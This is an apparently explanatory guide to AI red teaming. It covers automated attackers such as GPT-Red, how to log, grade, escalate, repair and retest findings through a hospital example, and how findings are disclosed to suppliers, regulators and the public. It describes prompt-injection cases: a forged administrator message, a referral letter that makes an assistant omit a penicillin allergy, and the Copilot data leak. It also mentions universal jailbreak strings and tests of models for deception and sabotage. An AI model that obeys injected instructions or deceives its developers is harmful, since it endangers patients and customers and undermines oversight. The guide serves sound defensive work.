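A log can show that an attack worked 40 times in 1,000, but it doesn't necessarily show why. GPT-Red changed prices on the vending machine by sending a message with details forged to look as if a trusted administrator had written it. OpenAI could train the model to be less likely to act on such messages, or the machine's operator could have ordinary software check who sent a message before any price changes. A penetration tester would probably prefer the software check, because it works even when the model is fooled. The automated tester can repeat the attack to see whether either repair stops it. Someone who understands the business still has to judge whether the check would, for example, prevent staff from correcting a price at the weekend.

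OpenAI has automated one kind of repair by using GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, with each successful attack serving as an example of what to resist. When Wallace and colleagues repeated the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6. They also tested the model on particularly strong attacks and unfamiliar tasks kept out of its training. It resisted more than half of these attacks, and up to 89% on some sets.

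Those are large improvements, but an attacker who keeps trying can still succeed. Gray Swan's estimate of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol allowed 15 attempts at each scenario. If attempts are independent, a success rate of about 2% per attempt would produce that figure.

Only a developer can retrain a model this way. A bank that rents one has to rely mainly on permissions, filters and the instructions it gives the model, and people usually have to choose among these. Any repair can also make a system refuse legitimate requests. OpenAI tested for this and reports no loss of normal abilities. The bank should check this for itself by asking its chatbot a few hundred ordinary questions after each repair.

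### What automation means for hiring

Some people expect automation to replace human testers, at least for routine attacks. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) describes GPT-Red as doing on its own a job that human security teams normally do. *GPT-Red Is Setting the Tone for the New Vendor AI Red Team Baseline* (Schmidt and Xu, 2026), a note for clients of the consultancy Gartner, advises companies that sell AI products to prepare for automated red teaming. If this view is right, a company should hire fewer people to write prompts and more engineers to build and run automated testers.

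The other view is that automation changes what testers do. Bullwinkel and colleagues want people to prioritize risks, design attacks on whole systems and define new categories of harm. If so, a company should hire people who can turn a vague worry into a testable objective, check a judge's verdicts and investigate results that don't fit any existing category. It will also need more hours from domain experts.

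The evidence favours the first view for one fairly narrow job, writing prompt injections to achieve a goal someone else has set. A company with a tool as good as GPT-Red will probably find it hard to justify employing someone who does only that. The second view is more convincing for the rest of the work, because people still have to set the software's objectives and define what counts as failure.

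Automation can also create work. If a reviewer spends three minutes on each of the bank's 387 flagged replies, the review takes about 19 hours. If the bank runs ten times as many attacks because they cost little, it takes more than 190. A more accurate judge would reduce the review time, but the bank would first have to pay experts to show that it was more accurate. Some of those experts would have to read disturbing material to grade it, so automation doesn't remove the need to protect people's health.

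What a company should do depends on its size and what it makes. These suggestions are inferences from what the tools can do, since the studies of automated testers don't measure their effect on jobs:

- **A developer of advanced models** should hire machine-learning engineers to train automated attackers, and keep specialists in fields such as biology to judge the results.
- **The bank** should keep its penetration tester and retrain its prompt writer to run PyRIT or something similar. It should spend any savings on regular hours from a debt counsellor and someone from the fraud department.
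- **The 40-person booking company** probably shouldn't hire anyone new. Its part-time tester could rerun a small set of attacks automatically, and a receptionist from a clinic could read the doubtful replies.

Automation can make it harder to train junior staff. Beginners learn to recognise failures partly by writing simple attacks, which are also the easiest to automate. A company that automates all of them may find in three years that nobody on its team can tell when the automated judge is wrong. To prevent this, it could have each new tester spend the first month attacking systems by hand, then compare the results with the software's.

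The same comparison is useful before a company cuts a tester's job. For three months, the tester and the software should attack the same products separately, and someone else should count the serious failures that only one of them found. If the tester found none that the software had missed, the company should have that person test for a different risk before deciding that it no longer needs a tester.

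## How is a finding recorded, graded and passed to those who can fix it?

When a tester or an automated tool finds a failure, someone who can repair the system has to hear about it and be able to reproduce it. Suppose one of the hospital's testers adds a line of text to an invented referral letter, and the AI assistant's summary leaves out the patient's penicillin allergy. The hospital still has to measure this finding, grade it, choose someone to fix it and check that the repair works.

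### Logging and repeating the failure

The tester's log should already hold the letter, the patient's record, the summary and the time. The Japan AI Safety Institute advises teams to keep every log that an automated tool can produce. For manual tests, it recommends a proxy, a program that sits between the tester and the system and copies each attack. When an attack works, the tester should also take a screenshot of the output and of anything that shows the extent of the damage. A tester who relies on memory may forget the exact wording of the letter, and a slightly different letter may not work.

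Fabian and Rosenblatt explain that Google's blue team also uses the log, to tell the red team's activity from a real attack. The hospital's security staff need the same information, especially if the red team has asked them to switch off some monitoring or ignore certain alerts during the exercise, as the Japan AI Safety Institute allows. Otherwise they could mistake a real attack that week for the red team's work. When the tests end, the red team should tell everyone involved and ask the IT department to delete the team's temporary accounts and restore any relaxed defences.

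Next, the tester repeats the attack 100 times with the same letter and patient record, starting a new session each time. The allergy is missing from six of the summaries. The tester then runs the record another 100 times without the added text, and the allergy appears every time. If the text made no difference, all six failures would fall in the same set of 100 only about 3% of the time, so the text probably caused them. Without this comparison, the hospital might spend weeks filtering letters when the assistant sometimes omits allergies anyway.

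### How much 100 trials can show

The assistant failed in 6% of the trials, but another 100 trials would probably give a slightly different figure. The 95% Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. For a failure rate *p* in *n* trials, with *z* = 1.96, its limits are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For six failures in 100, the interval runs from about 2.8% to 12.5%. If the hospital repeated the exercise many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true failure rate.

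Many people use a simpler formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 1.3% to 10.7% here. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated data with known true rates. With 100 trials, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely when a test finds no failures, because the interval shrinks to zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the system never fails. For simple tests with fewer than a few hundred trials, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian alternative, and free software can calculate both.

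A tester who made only 15 trials could easily have missed the problem. If the true rate is 6%, the chance of 15 good summaries in a row is 0.94^15, or about 40%. The true rate could lie anywhere in the Wilson interval, so the chance of missing the problem could be as low as one in seven or as high as two in three. A tester needs 49 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs 6% of the time.

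These calculations assume that the trials are independent, meaning each has the same chance of failing whatever happened in the others. Repeating one letter in fresh sessions comes fairly close to independence, provided the assistant has no access to earlier sessions and doesn't reuse a stored summary. But the result then applies only to that letter and that patient.

The tester could instead use ten patients' records and run each one ten times. If all six failures came from one patient's record, the average would still be 6%, but the evidence would be weaker than that from 100 independent trials. The usual correction for grouped data raises the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, from 2.4 to 5.7 percentage points. Bowyer and colleagues found that even with this correction, confidence intervals were unreliable in small samples, and they favour Bayesian methods for such cases. The hospital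 should also check that patient's record, which may give the engineers a clue to the cause. The allergy might appear only in an old clinic letter, for example.

The tester should also record the system's settings, including its level of randomness. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, tried 100 harmful prompts at different levels of randomness. The average success rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest levels, but individual prompts' chances of success varied much more as randomness increased. An engineer who tries to reproduce the allergy failure with different settings may therefore get a very different failure rate.

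### Microsoft's record format

Microsoft's AI Red Team describes an attack under five headings, which Bullwinkel and colleagues set out in their paper. The hospital's record might look like this:

| Field | What it covers | The hospital's entry |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or product under test | The summary assistant, with its version, settings and the date |
| Actor | The person the tester is imitating, who may or may not be hostile | An outsider who can send a referral letter, or a clinic that includes similar text by accident |
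| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages of the attack, the methods, and the steps to reproduce it | Prompt injection through a letter; 6 failures in 100 trials, and none in 100 without the text; copies of the letter, patient record and log |
| Weakness | What makes the attack possible | The assistant follows instructions in letters, and nothing compares its summary with the allergy list |
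| Impact | What could happen as a result | A doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it |

The format works for both security and safety failures. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker exploits an outdated component in a video-processing system. In another, an ordinary user generates images that may reinforce gender stereotypes.

Separating the weakness from the impact is useful because engineers may otherwise fix only the example in front of them. If the record contained only "summary omitted penicillin allergy", an engineer might tell the assistant always to mention penicillin. The next letter could still make it omit a latex allergy or a warning about blood thinners.

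The five fields describe the attack but not the hospital's response. The hospital should add a severity grade with the reason for it, the name of the person responsible for the repair, a deadline and the result of the retest. OWASP also asks for specific recommendations with each finding. The tester can suggest a repair, but the engineers may know a better one.

### Why a pharmacist should help grade the finding

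OWASP suggests four levels of severity, which organisations can adapt:

- **Critical:** an immediate safety or security risk that needs immediate attention.
- **High:** a significant ethical or operational impact that needs a rapid response.
- **Medium:** a notable concern that needs a planned repair.
- **Low:** a minor issue to track and consider later.

These descriptions are easy to disagree about, and they don't set deadlines. The hospital could decide that a critical finding means switching off the affected feature the same day, while a high one allows a week for a repair. People choosing a grade would then know what action it requires and how soon.

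An engineer might reasonably grade the allergy failure as medium, because it happens in 6% of trials, it requires unusual text in a letter, and the rest of the summary is accurate. A pharmacist would consider what the doctor does after reading the summary. If it lists no allergies, a hurried doctor may assume the patient has none. If the letter is about a chest infection, the doctor may well prescribe an antibiotic. Co-amoxiclav, a common choice, contains a penicillin, but the patient may not recognise the danger from its name.

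The pharmacist also knows which later checks might catch the mistake. If the prescribing system compares every order with a complete allergy list, it will probably stop this one, but if the allergy appears only in a scanned letter, the system can't check for it. The pharmacist might grade the finding critical if doctors already use the summaries for real patients and no later check is reliable, or high if the prescribing system would catch most errors. A pharmacist can also lower a grade, for example when the "allergy" in a patient's record was only mild nausea.

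A finding can be serious even when the failure rate is low. If 50 such letters a month were about patients with serious allergies, the hospital could expect a 6% failure rate to produce about three dangerous summaries a month.

The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that a weakness may do no direct harm but still help with other attacks. For instance, if the assistant reveals its own instructions, no patient is harmed directly, but an attacker could use them to write a more effective letter. The record should link the two findings so that nobody grades the leak in isolation.

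If the engineer and the pharmacist still disagree, the hospital should record both grades and the reasons for each. It can use the higher grade until the head of risk decides.

### Urgent findings

If doctors are already using the assistant with real patients, one confirmed omission of a serious allergy is enough reason for the tester to call somebody. The tester can run 100 trials afterwards to measure the rate.

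The Japan AI Safety Institute wants the team to agree on this escalation path before testing starts, in step 5 of its 15-step process. It should cover dangerous findings and accidents during the test, such as a system that stops working. In step 11, when the team analyses the results, it must share any serious and urgent weakness immediately, before writing a report.

An escalation path needs names and phone numbers. At the hospital, the tester might call the manager responsible for the assistant, then the head of risk if the manager doesn't answer within 30 minutes. At least one of them needs the authority to switch the assistant off, even at night or on a weekend. The tester should also be free to call the head of risk first, since the manager may have reasons to play down the finding.

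OWASP says that clear escalation "might be the most important test" of a mature red team. The hospital can test its own procedure by having the tester report an imaginary critical finding on a Friday afternoon and timing how long the report takes to reach someone who could switch off the assistant. The tester should say at the start of the call that it is a drill.

### From the red team's report to a repair

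For findings that can wait, the Japan AI Safety Institute divides the rest of the work into five steps:

1. **Analysis (step 11).** The attack planner goes through the results with the IT and security departments and the manager responsible for the system. They confirm what an attacker would need, and discuss the possible damage.
2. **The red team's report (step 12).** The planner sets out the facts, including the actual attack and response, why the team counted it as a success, and whether the people running the system noticed. The manager and others check the report for factual errors.
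3. **The final report (step 13).** The manager uses the planner's report to assess the likelihood of an attack and its effect on the business, and suggests a direction for repairs. Senior management sees this report if necessary.
4. **The improvement plan (step 14).** The manager sets priorities with the security, IT and risk departments, then asks senior management to approve the plan.
5. **Follow-up (step 15).** Management meetings review progress, and someone checks that the repairs work.

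The two reports have different purposes. Reviewers of the first have to settle what happened before anyone argues about its consequences. At the hospital, they could agree that the assistant left out the allergy six times in 100 even if they disagreed about whether to delay the launch.

The manager writes the report that senior management is most likely to read. A manager who is worried about the launch date could describe the allergy failure as "occasional incomplete summaries". The hospital can guard against this by attaching the red team's report, unedited, to the manager's.

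The plan should name one person to own each repair. If it gives the job to "IT", everyone in the department may assume that a colleague is doing it. For incidents, OWASP recommends a RACI matrix, a table that lists who is responsible for a task, who is accountable for the result, and whom to consult or inform. The same table works for findings. For the allergy failure, a particular engineer would be responsible for the repair and the manager accountable for getting it done. They would consult the pharmacist and inform the doctors who use the assistant.

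The Institute advises making repairs in stages. As an emergency measure, the hospital could stop the assistant from reading letters from outside and tell doctors to check allergies in the full record. As a provisional measure, an engineer could use ordinary software to copy the allergy list from the patient's record and display it beside the summary, whatever the model writes. The fundamental repair would be a model much less likely to follow instructions in letters, and the hospital would have to get that model from its supplier.

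The temporary fix works even when the model is fooled, but it can't display an allergy that appears only in an old letter. The Institute recommends combining measures that prevent failures with measures that detect and respond to them. The hospital could also have software flag any summary that omits a listed allergy, and plan how to contact patients if a dangerous summary has already reached a doctor.

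### Who receives what

OWASP's 2026 manual expects teams to explain their results to executives, engineers and compliance staff, according to NeuralTrust. These groups have different decisions to make, so sending them all the same 40-page report would waste most of their time. For the allergy failure, the hospital could divide the information like this:

| Recipient | What they receive | What they need to do |
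|---|---|---|
| Engineers | The full record, the letter, the test patient's file, the settings and all 200 trials | Reproduce the failure and repair it |
| Product owner (the manager responsible for the assistant) | One page with the severity grade, possible repairs and deadline | Choose a repair and find the staff for it |
| Security | The letter's route into the system, the log, and any alerts it caused | Search real letters for similar text and improve detection |
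| Legal and policy staff | The facts, the rule that the output broke, and whether the failure could have affected real patients | Work out the hospital's legal duties, and write a rule if none covers omissions |
| Executives | A paragraph on what could happen to a patient, who owns the repair and when it is due | Approve the plan, or take responsibility for a delay |

The doctors in the pilot also need a short warning the same day, but neither they nor the executives need the text that caused the failure. The Japan AI Safety Institute calls for strict security around the report because attackers could use it.

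An executive may find it hard to picture a danger from its severity grade, and Google's attack narratives can help. According to Fabian and Rosenblatt, they describe the effects of each simulated attack and how well the defences held up, and Google uses them to guide its security research, development and spending.

The hospital's narrative could be short. A clinic refers a man with a chest infection, and its letter contains a sentence near the end addressed to the AI assistant. The assistant writes a clear summary that doesn't mention his penicillin allergy. The doctor has eight minutes for the appointment, reads only the summary and prescribes co-amoxiclav. The prescribing system has no record of the allergy, so it raises no alarm.

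A reader can see several places where the hospital could prevent the harm, only one of which involves the model. But a vivid narrative can make a rare event seem likely, so the red team should include the failure rate and distinguish what it demonstrated from what it inferred. In this case it demonstrated only that the assistant can leave out the allergy.

Regular meetings keep less urgent findings from being neglected. OWASP recommends holding them between the red team and the other groups involved, and agreeing on a process for sharing findings. At the hospital, the tester, the manager, a security engineer and the pharmacist could meet for half an hour every week. They would give each new finding a grade and an owner, then ask the owners of overdue repairs why they are late. Once a month, the executives would see a list of serious findings that had missed their deadlines.

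### Testing the repair

After an engineer changes the system, someone has to try the attack again. The Japan AI Safety Institute lets teams check the system's settings, review documents or repeat the red teaming if necessary. For the allergy failure, the hospital needs new trials, because nobody can tell from the settings how the model will respond to a letter. The Institute also has the red team disband once management approves the improvement plan, before the retest. The hospital should therefore book a tester for the retest before the team disbands.

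Suppose the supplier provides a new version of the model, and the tester sees no failures in 100 trials. If the true failure rate were still 6%, this would happen in only about one in 500 such tests, so the new version is probably better. But if the true rate were 3%, the tester would still see 100 good summaries about 5% of the time, so the tester can't comfortably rule out a rate near 3%. The two-sided Wilson interval extends slightly higher, to 3.7%.

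At a 3% success rate, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 78% chance (1 − 0.97^50) of succeeding at least once. This again assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. An attacker who learned from each failure might do better, while one who kept sending a letter that never worked with a particular record would do worse.

The hospital would need about 300 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1% with the same confidence, and about 3,000 to rule out 0.1%. Even at a rate of 1%, 50 independent attempts would cause at least one failure about 40% of the time. This is another reason to display the allergy list with ordinary software, which an engineer can test in the conventional way.

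The tester must also measure the same thing before and after the repair. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that people often compare attack success rates that aren't comparable. Their example is a medical study that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. The second treatment might look better only because its patients had less time to die.

The hospital could make a similar mistake. Suppose the first tester generated ten summaries for each letter and counted the attack as a success if at least one omitted the allergy. If each summary had a 6% chance of omitting it, the attack would succeed on about 46% of letters. If the second tester then generated only one summary per letter, the success rate would be about 6%, and the hospital could report a large improvement even though nobody had fixed anything.

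An automated judge's mistakes can also distort the comparison. A program that searches the summary for the word "penicillin" would accept "no known reaction to penicillin", which is worse than leaving the allergy out. The pharmacist should read some summaries from before and after the repair without knowing which are which.

The retest should include new letters as well as the original, because the engineers may have fixed only the wording they saw. It should also include ordinary letters, in case the new version refuses to summarise them.

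### Closing the finding

The hospital should decide what counts as a successful repair before it sees the results. For the allergy failure, it might require the allergy list to appear beside every test summary, 300 trials with varied letters to produce no omissions, and the pharmacist to accept the remaining risk. Someone other than the engineer who made the repair should then close the finding, or leave it open until an executive signs to accept the risk.

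OWASP wants each finding documented in a growing knowledge base that informs later tests. The hospital's entry should include the attack, the repairs that didn't work and the reason for the severity grade. Otherwise a new engineer may try the same failed repair two years later, or a new manager may not understand why a missing line was graded critical.

People should be able to search the knowledge base by weakness. If the hospital later buys a tool that drafts discharge letters, its testers could search for "follows instructions in documents" and find the allergy case, even though the two products have different uses. The original attack is now one of the automatic tests. If it works again, the hospital should reopen the old finding so that the owner can see what the earlier repair missed.

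### Which metrics are useful?

Red teams often report how many failures they have found. OWASP includes the number of vulnerabilities among its measures of success, and its sample metrics for showing a team's value include tests per week and the total amount of text processed. These figures show how busy the team is, but OWASP adds that the real measure is whether an exercise effectively tested the agreed uses and attack scenarios.

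Counting findings rewards testers for choosing easy targets. One tester could spend a week getting the assistant to use 40 different rude words and report 40 findings, while another spends the week on referral letters and reports only the missing allergy. If the hospital pays bonuses by the number of findings, most of the findings it gets will be like the rude words. It could count all 40 as one weakness, but a falling total would still be hard to interpret, because the system may have become safer or the testers may have stopped looking in the right places.

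The number of findings that engineers fix is more informative. Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests, analyses the results of its own tests each year. Its *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2025) reported that organisations had fixed 21% of the flaws in their generative AI applications. In 2026, Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* reported that 38.4% of high-risk flaws in AI and language model systems had been fixed. This was the lowest rate for any type of system, and about half the 77.3% for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data.

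Cobalt also rated 32% of the AI systems' flaws as high-risk, compared with 12% across all its tests. Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* attributes the low repair rate largely to problems inside the models, which customers often can't fix themselves.

Cobalt's penetration tests cover more than 2,700 organisations, and an outside institute analysed the results. But these organisations chose to pay for testing, so they may take security more seriously than most. Cobalt also has a commercial interest in showing that the problem is serious. Its figures come from security tests, so they are a poor guide to how often companies fix safety failures such as bad advice to a grieving customer.

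Time to fix is also a useful measure, but a change in it can be hard to interpret. Between 2025 and 2026, the median time to resolve a high-risk AI flaw rose from 19 days to 36. Cobalt argues that this is good news, because teams that had fixed only the easy problems were now tackling harder ones. This is plausible, since the share of flaws resolved also rose, but slower work by engineers could have contributed to the longer times.

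A median repair time leaves out unrepaired findings. If a team fixes two of its ten serious findings within a week and ignores the other eight, its median is under a week. If it fixes six of ten the next year, the median may rise to a month even though the system is safer. A half-life counts unrepaired findings too, because it measures how long it takes to fix half of all findings. For high-risk flaws of all kinds, Cobalt reports a half-life of 10 days in the best organisations and 249 days in the worst.

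Executives may not know which group their own organisation is in. In Cobalt's survey of 450 security professionals, 57% of senior executives believed their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, but only 15% of the people doing the work agreed. The hospital's executives should therefore see dates taken directly from the records, rather than a manager's summary of progress.

Recurrence, the share of closed findings that come back, shows whether repairs last. A team can't easily lower it by closing findings too early, because the automatic tests will find many of them again. But the rate is imprecise when few findings have been closed. If three of the hospital's 12 closed findings return, the rate is 25%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 9% to 53%. The team will learn more from investigating why each of the three came back than from the rate itself.

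The hospital could put five figures on one page for its monthly meeting: serious findings past their deadline, the age of the oldest one, closed findings that have returned, reported failures that turned out to be false alarms, and planned risk scenarios that nobody has tested. If the page shows 30 serious findings waiting to be fixed, the hospital should probably hire another engineer before another tester.

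## Which findings are shared outside the organisation, and on what terms?

The hospital can display its allergy list beside every summary, but only the supplier can provide a model that is less likely to follow instructions in letters, so someone has to tell the supplier about the failure. Other hospitals that use the assistant would want to know too, but anyone who wished to harm a patient could use the same information. The hospital therefore has to decide who gets the letter that caused the failure, who gets only a warning, and when.

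| Recipient | What an organisation usually sends | When | What it usually withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier of the product or model | The full record, including the attack and the settings | As soon as a tester confirms the failure | Real customers' or patients' data |
| Other developers | The type of attack and the defences that helped | After warning the supplier, or at once if criminals already use the attack | Trade secrets and customers' names |
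| Regulators | The incidents and risk assessments that the law covers | By a legal deadline | Lawyers' advice |
| Outside evaluators | Models, documents and logs within an agreed scope | During the assessment | Anything outside the scope |
| The public | A summary of the tests, failure rates and safeguards | At release, or after a repair | Working attacks, dangerous answers and commercial secrets |

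### Coordinated disclosure

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the party that can fix it, then publishes later on agreed terms. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw. The delay in publishing protects customers while the vendor works on a repair, and the deadline discourages the vendor from putting the work off. AI developers also find flaws in other companies' programs, increasingly with the help of their own models. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) explains how the company reports these flaws to vendors and open-source maintainers.

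Telling the vendor privately before publishing can work for AI products too. In 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak a user's data. They told Microsoft privately and published after Microsoft had fixed the problem on its own servers. It helped that Microsoft controlled the whole product and could block the route the data took out.

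Other AI flaws affect several companies at once. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), by Zou, Wang and colleagues, describes strings of characters that got past the safeguards of open-weight models. Some of the strings also worked on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. The researchers told the companies before publishing, but it is hard to coordinate warnings to several developers. If four are ready after a month and the fifth needs six, publishing early exposes the fifth developer's customers to attack, while waiting leaves the other developers' customers uninformed about the flaw. Developers also cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

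A developer may also be unable to fix a flaw completely. Some of Gray Swan's attacks worked even against GPT-6 Astra. After 90 days, an attack may work less often but still work. The finder and the developer should therefore agree at the start on what counts as fixed. For the hospital's assistant, this could be the standard the hospital uses to close the finding.

Some findings stay dangerous after the developer has fixed the model. If a tester gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the explanation is just as useful to a murderer after the developer has blocked the prompt, whereas a description of a software flaw can't do much harm once customers have installed the patch. The tester can publish the type of failure, its frequency and the model's version, but should share the explanation only with the developer and, if necessary, the authorities.

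### Reporting a flaw to the supplier

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that people outside AI companies often have no good way to report the flaws they find. A security researcher can usually apply for a bounty, but a teacher who notices that a chatbot gives worse advice in one dialect may find only a feedback button. Researchers may also keep quiet because the developer's terms of use forbid the kind of testing that revealed the flaw.

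Longpre and colleagues propose a standard flaw report, which would record the system's version, the steps to reproduce the failure, the policy it breaks, and its likely severity and frequency. They want developers to accept reports of all kinds of flaws and to promise legal protection to people who follow agreed rules for testing. They also propose a coordination centre, which would pass each report to every developer and public body that needs it. This would help when one attack works on several companies' models, but criminals would want to steal the centre's collection of attacks. The paper argues for this system but doesn't test it.

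Companies have adopted some of these ideas. OpenAI invites reports from hackers acting in good faith, and its safety bounty pays for some findings that aren't security flaws. But the hospital's letter, which works 6% of the time, would not meet the bounty's 50% threshold for prompt injection.

The hospital is a paying customer, so it can report the failure directly to the supplier. Because its testers used invented records, it can send the letter, the patient's file and all 200 summaries without exposing anyone. If doctors are already using the assistant, the hospital should send these on the day the tester confirms the failure. It should withhold real letters and any diagram of its network that the supplier doesn't need.

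If the supplier rents the model from a larger developer, the hospital should ask the supplier to forward the report and confirm that it has done so. It's easier to settle this in the contract, along with the hospital's right to warn other customers. A hospital that has agreed to keep every fault in the product confidential may need legal advice before warning another hospital.

### Warning other developers

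In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. A developer that discovers a new jailbreak could warn its competitors before anyone tries it on them. The members exchange these warnings in confidence, so outsiders can't tell how many they send or whether anybody acts on them. A bank or hospital benefits only if its AI supplier belongs to the forum and fixes the flaw.

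Public catalogues reach more people but give them less detail. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, publishes ATLAS, a free catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS groups its entries by the attacker's goal and method, and includes case studies of real attacks and research demonstrations. The hospital's tester could label the referral letter with the ATLAS entry for indirect prompt injection. A tester at the bank who finds the same weakness in a scanned payslip could use the same label, and each could then look up what had helped the other.

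ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attack methods, doesn't tell a buyer whether a particular product has a flaw. In 2024 MITRE began a scheme to fill some of this gap, in which companies exchange anonymised reports of AI incidents. ATLAS also deals mainly with attackers, so it is poorly suited to cases like the false refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer. The AI Incident Database, which collects public reports of harm, suits that case better.

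### What regulators have to be told

Developers of the most advanced models have reporting duties in both the EU and California. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets both sets of rules.

Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model, normally before release. It describes the risks, the evaluations and the safeguards, so red-team results can reach a regulator even when nobody has come to harm. Signatories must also report serious incidents that involve their models. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

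- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to people's health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model that includes the results of their risk assessments and how much outsiders were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

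Developers in California have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Few red-team findings will qualify, because the definition covers events such as an injury that follows from the theft of a model's weights or from loss of control over a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A company therefore doesn't have to report deception as an incident if its red team provoked it on purpose, even if the finding is important.

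SB 53 lets companies remove from what they publish trade secrets and details that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services is due to publish anonymised summaries of them each year, so the public will learn how common the incidents are.

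Neither set of rules covers a hospital that only uses an AI system, but older laws may. In the EU, an organisation generally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority after it discovers a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A test with invented records isn't a breach, but if the hospital's assistant puts one patient's details into another's summary during the test, the hospital should search its real summaries straight away, because the 72 hours will start if the same thing has happened there.

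Companies can also report voluntarily. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, one organisation answered "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports, including those from other organisations, to identify risks. The answer would have been more useful with an example of something the organisation had changed.

### System cards

Most of what the public learns about a developer's red teaming comes from system cards, which describe a model's testing, risks and safeguards. Developers usually publish a card when they release the model. The card may include outside testers' results, but the developer decides which ones. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant".

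Readers can sometimes check a system card against the tester's own account. Apollo Research lists its assessments of OpenAI models on its *Scheming research* page, such as its July 2026 tests of GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage, with a summary of the main findings. If a serious result appeared there but not in the system card, readers could ask why it was left out.

Feffer, Sinha and three colleagues (2024) surveyed recent exercises and the research literature in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, published in January 2024. They found no agreement on what red teaming was for or what it should cover. Companies published very different amounts of detail, and there was no standard for what a report should contain. Feffer and Sinha accepted that red teaming could be valuable when done in private, but warned that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater".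 They offered a list of questions for organisers to answer, as a first step towards a common standard.

Since then, California has required large developers to publish some information, and the EU code has let regulators see the evaluations regularly. OWASP and the Japan AI Safety Institute have published guidance on what a red team should record. The better system cards now give enough detail for readers to interpret a result. For example, Gray Swan's figure of 8.5% for Astra would mean little without the information that the test allowed 15 attempts.

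Developers still have no common format for red-team results, so the success rates on two cards may not be comparable. Cards also don't normally list the risks that nobody tested. A buyer can ask the supplier how many attempts each figure is based on and what the team planned to test but didn't.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

A developer can avoid publishing sensitive evidence by letting trusted outsiders examine it and publish their conclusions. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The six team members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

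Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything itself because some of the information could help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It wants its evaluators to be independent, so they shouldn't, for instance, own shares in the company. It can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

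Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is partly helpful, but bank examiners have legal authority, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it and could presumably ask it to leave.

Two METR reports from that autumn show how much the terms can matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic block the review or redact any part of it. They saw only the company's internal risk report. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments.

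Another METR team had much better access. It spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though the figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

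Anthropic did not interfere with a critical review that it could have blocked, but it removed a lot from a later report that it largely agreed with. Two reports are too few to be sure why, but the difference probably has more to do with protecting confidential information than with avoiding embarrassment, since a company has more to redact when evaluators see more confidential material.

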